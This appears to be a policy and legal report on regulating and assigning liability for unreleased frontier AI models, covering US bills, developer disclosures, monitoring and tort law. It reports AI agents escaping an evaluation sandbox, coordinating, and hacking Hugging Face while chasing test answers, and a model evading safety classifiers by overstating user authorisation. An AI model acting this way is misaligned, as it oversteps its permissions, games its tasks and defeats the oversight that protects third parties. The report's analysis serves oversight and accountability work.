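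A yearly audit is also slow. If the hypothetical developer is covered in Illinois, its staff will have used the model for ten months before the audit requirement begins. In version A, the model will also have been publicly available for four of those months.

Other duties may also start late. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before Pritzker signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start date for both transparency reports and audits. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Technology by Policy* (2026), a technology supplier's timeline, gives the same year for the framework and the internal-use summaries. If Carahsoft is right, incident reports will be Illinois's main source of information about internal models throughout 2027.

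### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) identified three serious proposals for frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

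The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff has introduced, has a release trigger, because a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. The rule is strict, but it could leave the most dangerous models in internal use, because a developer that is refused approval still has the model. To prevent this, the power to block dangerous models would also need to cover use by the developer's own staff.

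The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published it as a discussion draft, which comes before formal introduction. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models the public has never heard of. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for some harms. These are the strongest federal proposals on internal use, but most of them would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the draft on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, ten months after the hypothetical model's release in version A.

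Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Its trigger is harder to classify. A power to block models seems best suited to release, because a regulator can withhold permission for a launch much more easily than it can supervise what a company runs on its own computers. The evaluations could start before release if the regulator had access to unreleased models.

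Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That standard would be especially hard to meet for an internal model, because the best evidence would be inside the company. No member of Congress had introduced the draft by early December.

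Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for lacking verification, has proposed a disclosure rule triggered by internal use. Its October framework, which is not a bill, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, whether or not they release the models they use or the ones they develop, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Disclosure alone would not make the research safer, but regulators cannot set sensible limits on AI R&D automation until they know how much of it is happening.

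The White House has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline applies whether or not a developer releases a model, but how useful the audits are for internal models will depend on what the auditors can examine.

Federal bills could also cancel the state duties. A June 2026 draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some, although the company told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. ARI's framework has no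 legal force, so it leaves state law as it is.

### American triggers compared

The table leaves out incident reports, which the state laws can require at any stage. For the federal proposals, it lists only the main features that news coverage describes, and a dash means the coverage mentions no such duty.

| Law or proposal | Duty at training | Duty at internal use | Duty at release |
|---|---|---|---|
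| SB 53, California (in force) | Framework | Review before extensive use; summaries for the state | Transparency report |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (replaced) | None | Protocol and safeguards; no use at unreasonable risk | Protocol and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Disclosure statement; framework | Review before extensive use; summaries for the state | Transparency report |
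| Illinois act (from January 2027, with some duties from 2028) | Framework, probably | Summaries for the state; compliance audits | Transparency report |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (bill) | Possible limits on computing power | Reports on automated research; outside examiners; possible limits on computing power | Possible court order against deployment |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | – | – | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Possible limits on capability growth | Government evaluators inside the company | Government can block a dangerous model |
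| FRONTIER Act (bill) | – | – | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | – | – | Government can block a model through a court |
| ARI's framework (policy proposal) | – | Disclosure of AI's role in building new models | – |

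## What developers disclose about internal use

California receives summaries of internal-use risks, and New York will start receiving them in January 2027, but they are confidential and can contain very little information. Most of what the public knows about internal models therefore comes from documents that companies chose to publish, which vary widely.

### One report for three sets of rules

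In April 2026, Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a common standard for internal-use reports, designed so that a single report would satisfy the California and New York laws and the EU code of practice. They deliberately ask for more than the legal minimum.

Under the proposal, a developer first compares an internal system with the models it has released. The developer must report the system if it is more capable than those models, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new kind of training that makes bad goals harder to rule out. If the system weakens the developer's previous argument that internal use is safe, or if a serious and unforeseen incident occurs, the developer sends regulators an updated argument within 14 days. Otherwise the developer reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

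Staff start using the hypothetical model on 1 March 2027, so the update would be due by about 15 March, 11 weeks before California would receive its first summary. Staff could still be using the model before any regulator knew about it.

The report covers two sources of danger. A model may act harmfully on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor may misuse, steal or alter it. Either could lead to sabotaged research, a catastrophic attack or a stolen copy of the weights. For each source, the developer presents evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

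| | Model acting on its own | Employee or contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Benchmark scores; share of the company's real engineering tasks it can complete; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more it helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved; cheating on tasks; misbehaviour seen in daily use | Background checks; security violations; number of people flagged as a concern |
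| Opportunity | Permissions; share of known bad behaviour that monitoring catches; tests in which models try to defeat the controls | Number of people with each level of access, including to versions without safety filters |

Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken as models improve, and arguments about motive to matter most in the long run. Motive is also the hardest to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour in tests.

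Some of the indicators would show how far AI R&D automation has gone. A company would report how much computing power it uses for experiments that AI models designed and how much for those that people designed. It would also compare the cost of running models for research with its researchers' salaries. These figures would probably be more informative to a regulator than benchmark scores, because they describe work that models are already doing.

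Developers would give evidence about employees only to regulators, in a confidential annex, because describing access rules and monitoring could help a malicious insider. They could publish a summary of the evidence about the model's behaviour, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

One weakness of the proposal is that a developer need only argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This standard becomes easier to meet as public models become more dangerous. The report also leaves out hackers without inside help, on the grounds that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one. But a thief would gain more from stealing the internal model if it were much more capable than the released one.

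*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026), published the same month, presents a similar framework. It weighs the benefits and limitations of disclosing each category of information, and developers could use it for both public documents and private reports.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies, five of which returned its survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Three of the survey's questions were about broad internal deployment, meaning that many teams have access to a model for normal work. The published results show only two answers to each of these questions, one of them from OpenAI.

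| Question | OpenAI's answer | The other published answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did outside safety tests finish before or after broad internal deployment? | After | Before |
| What safety testing does the company require for broad internal deployment? | Chose "other" and described its work on internal risks | Formal requirements, less strict than those for release |
| Which safeguards does it require? | Referred to its previous answer | Filters against misuse, logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all internal interactions, and live monitoring |

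OpenAI said that a model with strong hacking abilities could plausibly succeed if it tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, so it was speeding up work on internal safeguards. It also described a monitoring system in which a reasoning model reads the full record, including the written reasoning, of all standard internal uses of coding agents. The description does not mention evaluations, such as the one the agents were taking part in when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

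Answers varied more in the previous survey, in late 2025. One company told the Future of Life Institute that it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, and another said it took the same care as for release. In that survey too, OpenAI's outside tests came after broad internal deployment. The two surveys can't establish a trend, because Meta replied only in 2026 and xAI only in 2025.

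Anthropic received the highest grade in the summer index, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades average the judgments of seven experts, so they are less useful here than the specific criticisms. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use and prevent its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

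### Checks before internal use

Of the three leading developers, Anthropic has published the most about what it does before its staff use a model. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, its system card for Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and safety tests) describes a 24-hour review before internal deployment. Part of the review checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. The review is short compared with the more than two weeks that two companies in the summer survey gave an outside tester with a model before release.

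The table compares what the three companies have disclosed. OpenAI's rule on critical capability dates from its late-2025 survey answer.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing around internal use | 24-hour review beforehand, for Mythos Preview | Outside tests after broad internal deployment; alignment tests once staff start using a model | Framework gives example safeguards for high-stakes internal use |
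| What triggers extra steps for an unreleased model | Significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated R&D than in models already analysed in public | "Critical" capability, reached or forecast, requires safeguards during development | A critical capability level that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| Who hears about it | The public, within 30 days | No written policy of notifying authorities | The company "aims" to inform governments where this would help safety |

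Anthropic's 30-day rule comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that a model poses significantly greater risks, which may be well after staff start using it. The rule for internal models also omits chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's rule for released models includes. An employee could misuse an internal model, though the omission makes sense if the main concern is a malicious customer.

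### Thresholds for AI R&D automation

Anthropic's policy sets two alternative thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second applies if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the rate seen before AI contributed significantly to research. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further.

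Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). This is much harder to achieve than doubling each researcher's output, because progress does not increase in proportion to research effort.

Anthropic may be close to the second threshold. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is about twofold, but that estimate is uncertain and covers well-defined tasks rather than capabilities as a whole. Whether the threshold is judged to be met therefore depends heavily on who decides, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

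If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has removed so much information that readers cannot judge the report's conclusions, an independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment.

Anthropic can change the thresholds, and it issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the April revision clarified that the second threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would modify the threshold or find a way to ignore it. This is speculation, but a voluntary policy does not prevent a developer from doing either.

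The Future of Life Institute criticized other companies' thresholds more strongly in its summer index. It asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It found no data on AI R&D in xAI's evaluations and no published safety framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

### What the law required and what companies volunteered

California's law requires a large developer to publish its framework and, once it deploys a model, a transparency report. No law required Anthropic to tell the public in August 2026 about a model it had no plans to release.

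Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses an unreleased model, which it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released.

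Anthropic has also volunteered unflattering information. In its April risk update on Mythos Preview, it acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider these errors a significant danger at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but thought the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it reported that it had caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers while monitoring internal use, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised.

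In November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by six weeks to improve safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The announcement made the model's existence public, but delaying a release does not by itself stop staff from using the model.

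Anthropic probably has more legal freedom to withhold a risk report than to publish a misleading one. It describes its scaling policy as voluntary and says that it handles laws such as California's in separate compliance documents, so publishing a risk report late might break the policy without breaking the law. But California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk should still apply to what the report says.

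### What outsiders cannot check

Even a reviewer who agrees with a company's conclusions may be unable to confirm them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

METR also reviewed part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they could test Anthropic's reasoning but not the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

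A developer's choice of which risks to analyze also limits what its report reveals. Zvi objects that Anthropic's analysis of misalignment focuses on models that intend harm, whereas most of the damage in OpenAI's July incidents was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals. The same objection applies to the reporting standard that Maheshwari and colleagues propose, which excludes unintentional failures.

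Monitoring is perhaps the hardest thing to judge from a document. Anthropic's August report describes in a detailed appendix how the company monitors its models, including during training and evaluations. Yet the office of U.S. Rep. Casar notes in a letter that the earliest of Anthropic's own incidents occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Zvi counts 141,006 evaluation runs in which models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and three incidents in which the models hacked real websites.

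Anthropic already had the transcripts, so the failure was in reviewing them. A regulator could test for this by planting known examples of bad behaviour in the logs and measuring how many the company finds and how quickly. Maheshwari and colleagues ask developers to report that kind of detection rate for monitors that use AI, but neither California nor New York requires it.

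## Who pays when an unreleased model causes harm

When a developer's monitoring fails, its models can harm people who never used them. Tort law, the branch of civil law that compensates people for wrongful injury, determines whether those people can make the developer pay. It applies to AI companies as it does to other businesses, and much of it applies whether or not a model has been released. But some of the rules most helpful to victims apply only to products that a business has sold or otherwise supplied.

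### What a victim has to prove

Most American tort claims over accidents are for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Suppose a builder leaves a trench uncovered overnight and a passer-by falls in and breaks an ankle. The builder owed passers-by reasonable care and breached that duty by leaving the trench open. A cover would have prevented the fall, and a broken ankle is a kind of damage the law compensates.

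Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. If isolating a test environment costs $1 million and removes a 5% chance of a $50 million loss, the expected loss of $2.5 million exceeds the cost, so a company that skips the precaution is negligent.

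Under strict liability, a victim must prove that the defendant caused the harm but not that the defendant was careless. A company that blasts rock with dynamite, for example, must pay for any neighbours' walls the blast cracks, however careful the company was. Not having to prove carelessness matters a great deal for AI, because outsiders rarely know enough about a developer's precautions to show what was wrong with them.

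### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is the best test so far of how these rules apply to an unreleased model. It happened during an evaluation of several models' hacking abilities, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model never meant for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had begun training that model by reinforcement learning that spring. The evaluated models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the aim was to measure what they could do.

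The agents that escaped and broke into Hugging Face were mostly looking for answers to the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly concluded that the grading program would require more, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, as far as the company knew on 16 July, the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. Nobody was injured, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later established that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

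Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He made the request in a meeting and on social media, and a court would need a legal basis to order OpenAI to provide it.

Officials have not always described the model's status accurately. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says no outsider ever received it. Whether the model was released determines whether some of the rules below apply.

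### Negligence

A developer can be liable for negligence even if it never sold the model. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and a developer can owe that care to strangers as well as customers.

Hugging Face's bigger obstacle is that its losses may count as purely financial, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for such losses in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a gas leak could not recover lost income because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. Much of Hugging Face's cost was staff time and forensic work. It could reply that the agents damaged its property by compromising servers it then had to rebuild. That argument is reasonable, but a court might reject it. If the agents had instead shut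 down a hospital's ventilators, injured patients would not face this obstacle because they could claim for physical harm.

The evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm is strong, and much of it comes from OpenAI itself. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the messages were. The security team fixed what it found, testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

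Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and don't require the defendant to have predicted each step. OpenAI could argue that it expected some cheating but not a coordinated attack on another company. Hugging Face itself found the intrusion unlike anything it had dealt with before. But a company that tests agents for their hacking ability, after some of them have already reached the internet, will struggle to argue that a hack was unforeseeable.

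California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) lists this law among the reasons for companies that run agents to worry. The law does not create strict liability, because the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm.

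Proof may be the hardest part of a case about an unreleased model, because a victim who doesn't know that the model exists cannot sue the company that built it. When Hugging Face published its statement, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was running that model. OpenAI reports that it made the connection on 20 July, after its monitoring had raised an alert the day before. The California Attorney General, however, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In either account, Hugging Face depended on OpenAI to confirm who was responsible.

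In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over evidence during a stage called discovery. A victim who sues can then demand the developer's logs, internal messages and test results, and question its engineers under oath. Few regulators of internal AI use have comparable powers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal computer-crime law, also allows some victims of hacking to sue. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under it when the intruder is an AI agent. The law fits such cases badly because its main offences require knowing or intentional access, and it rules out civil claims for negligent software design. OpenAI intended to run the test, not to enter Hugging Face's servers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore treats the case as one of harm without malicious intent.

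But the agents' records show that one of them reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. If an employee had written that, a court could readily infer that the employee knew the attack was unauthorized. The law is unsettled on whether a program's reasoning can supply the mental element for the company that runs it. Foley Hoag's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* raises the broader question of whether law designed for human attackers can deal with autonomous ones.

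### Product liability and the missing sale

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under section 1 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a business that sells or otherwise distributes a defective product is liable for the injuries and property damage the defect causes. Giving a product away can count as distribution, and injured bystanders can sue as well as buyers. Liability is strict for manufacturing defects, but for design defects the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the risk, which is closer to negligence.

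None of this applies to a model that has no seller or distributor, so Hugging Face would have had no claim under section 1, however defective the internal model was.

OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to the public, unlike an unreleased model, so Florida can at least argue in its suit over ChatGPT that product liability applies. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists two product liability claims and two negligence claims among the suit's ten, and describes the product claims as the most consequential. Courts are still working out whether AI software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

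During the break-in, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a separate OpenAI model, copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A lawyer might still argue that OpenAI had sold this model, but a court would probably treat the tested version as something OpenAI used rather than sold. Even if OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, the version in the evaluation had reduced safeguards and no customer had received it.

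Releasing a model therefore exposes its developer to another kind of liability. This probably affects the developer's decision much less than the revenue from a release does, but it creates a perverse incentive to keep a dangerous model in-house.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, carry strict liability even when nothing is sold. Under the Restatement's current test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

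Courts keep this category small. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to extend it to a company that had shipped a toxic, flammable chemical through a Chicago suburb in a leaking railway car. Careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so the court thought ordinary negligence law was enough.

The same reasoning would help OpenAI. Few companies test the hacking skills of frontier models with safeguards reduced, so the activity is hardly in common use. But if better isolation would have contained the agents, reasonable care would have removed most of the risk. A victim who argues that OpenAI was careless therefore weakens the claim that no amount of care would have been enough. A victim can plead both arguments in an American court but would find it hard to win on both.

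The argument would be much stronger against a developer that ran a model no known method could reliably contain. OpenAI's public warnings that its most capable agents are difficult to control could then become evidence against it. But the category covers only physical harm, so it offers little to a company whose files someone has copied.

### Treating agents like employees

An employer generally pays for the torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a courier runs over a pedestrian while making deliveries, the pedestrian can sue the courier company. The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in 2020 that courts should apply this principle by analogy to AI. If they did, Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was careless.

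Existing doctrine weighs against holding a developer liable for its model as an employer is liable for an employee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. An employer's liability for an employee also depends on the employee having committed a tort, and a program has no legal duties to breach.

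A court could avoid the second difficulty by asking how the law would treat a human who did the same thing. A human tester who hacked another company to find the answers would have committed a tort. The court would then have to decide whether the hacking fell within the scope of the job. Employers are often liable when staff do their assigned work by a forbidden method, and most of the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set. Employers are less often liable when staff pursue their own projects, and some agents had stopped working on their own tasks to help the group. One of them recorded that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

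If a company would be liable for harm a person caused while doing a job for it, I see no reason in principle for it to escape that liability by giving the job to software.

The developer chooses how the agent is trained, what it is permitted to do and when it runs, and so has more control over it than an employer has over a courier. Treating the developer like an employer is still only a proposal, however.

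### Europe's new product liability directive

European law will soon become more favourable to people harmed by unreleased software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability directive and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software accessed over the internet, and its recitals mention AI systems. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence.

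Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Two definitions greatly narrow this defence for a developer that never releases a model. Putting into service means the first use in the Union, in the course of a commercial activity, of a product that has not been placed on the market. Anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. A developer that gives its EU staff an internal AI system for their work therefore probably cannot use the defence.

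The directive also avoids the AI Act's uncertainty over in-house models, because it applies the same triggers to all software. A model inside an internal system would count as part of that product or as one of its components. The directive has no general research exemption.

A developer could still argue that a model under test is unfinished. The Court of Justice considered a related defence in *Veedfald* (2001), under the old directive. A Danish hospital had prepared a fluid for flushing a donated kidney, and the fluid ruined the kidney. The hospital argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation because the fluid had stayed within its own organisation. The Court rejected this because the hospital had used the fluid to treat a patient, but it accepted that the defence could cover a product whose manufacture was not yet complete. The defence might therefore protect a developer whose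 model causes harm during training, but it is much less likely to protect one whose staff already rely on the model.

The table applies strict product liability to the hypothetical model, supposing that it injures a bystander in Europe.

| Date of the accident | American product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027, only staff in California have access | No | No |
| 15 April 2027, EU staff have access too | No | Probably |
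| 15 September 2027, version A (released) | Yes, if the court treats the model as a product | Yes |
| 15 September 2027, version B (never released) | No | Probably |

The two "probably" entries apply if the harm comes from the system the EU staff use. If it comes from a more dangerous experimental version running only in California, the developer can argue that this version is a different product that nobody has put into service in the EU.

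If the defence fails, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, and presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses. These rules may help a victim more than strict liability itself when the developer has kept the model's existence secret.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if it had applied in July. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. Compensation covers death, injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data, but not the copying of a company's files.

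Businesses have to rely on national law, which usually requires fault. France is an important exception because its Civil Code makes people strictly liable for harm done by things in their keeping, though whether software is a "thing" is debatable.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The disclosure power would not have covered most internal research agents, because they are not high-risk under the AI Act, but the presumption could have helped companies in Hugging Face's position.

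### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. A government suit does not need to fit the categories of private tort law, and this one does not depend on whether anyone sold the model.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses the company of breaking its own policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure conditions under constant oversight. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

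The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law. The first forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which covers the allegedly misleading assurances. The second deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

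Nuisance law fits an unreleased model well, because judges developed it for activities on a defendant's own premises, such as a factory whose smoke drifts over the town. Courts can also use it to make defendants pay for prevention. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment requiring paint companies that had promoted lead paint to fund its removal from homes. The claim is harder to make here because this attack had one principal victim, while smoke and lead affect many people at once. Bonta has to persuade the court that the risk of further attacks already interferes with the public's rights.

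The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, along with restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two defendants together, less than the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, largely by counting individual marketing materials. The court orders would matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, which no official can do under SB 53.

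OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Other developers have had similar accidents, which is a fair point about who should face enforcement. But those accidents do not make the testing safe, and they may help Bonta show that the risk was foreseeable. The case is at its earliest stage, and the court has not ruled on the allegations.

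In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems that the companies cannot control, and ask for court orders against all five. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property.

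### Liability as a substitute for regulation

If developers expected to pay for all the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to take care from the first day of training, and legislators would not need to choose a trigger for regulation. The economist Steven Shavell explains when this works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and it avoids the cost of supervising activities that turn out to be harmless. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a suit.

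Developers that use AI models internally know far more about them than any regulator, which favours liability over regulation. But victims may never find out which model harmed them. If only one in four victims can identify the developer and win in court, the developer expects to pay for a quarter of the harm, and so will underinvest in safety.

A developer's inability to pay is an even more serious problem. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose only $500 billion, so its shareholders lose no more than if the damage had been $500 billion. Insurance can cover part of the shortfall for ordinary accidents, and insurers can require precautions, but coverage may not be available for a catastrophe. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites a November share filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm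 from a catastrophic AI incident.

Liability also comes after the harm. That is tolerable when a company copies a dataset, because a court can value the dataset and the company can pay for it. But compensation can't help people who have died, and after a large enough disaster there might be no working court to hear the claim.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that when an AI system causes an accident that could have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the risk the developer took. Developers would then pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop in these cases. He would also treat the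 training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and require developers to carry liability insurance.

Suppose a test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which no company could pay for. The expected cost of that risk is $100 million. The same test also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident with $5 million of damage. If courts award $1 billion in punitive damages after each minor accident, the developer expects to pay $100 million per test (one tenth of $1 billion), which equals the expected cost of the disaster risk it imposes on everyone else. It would then run the test only if the benefits were worth more than $100 million, or if it could make the test safer.

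The break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind. The damage was limited, but agents that can coordinate an attack on one company might have attacked something more important. Weil's proposal would cover an unreleased model because it depends on what the developer risked rather than what it sold.

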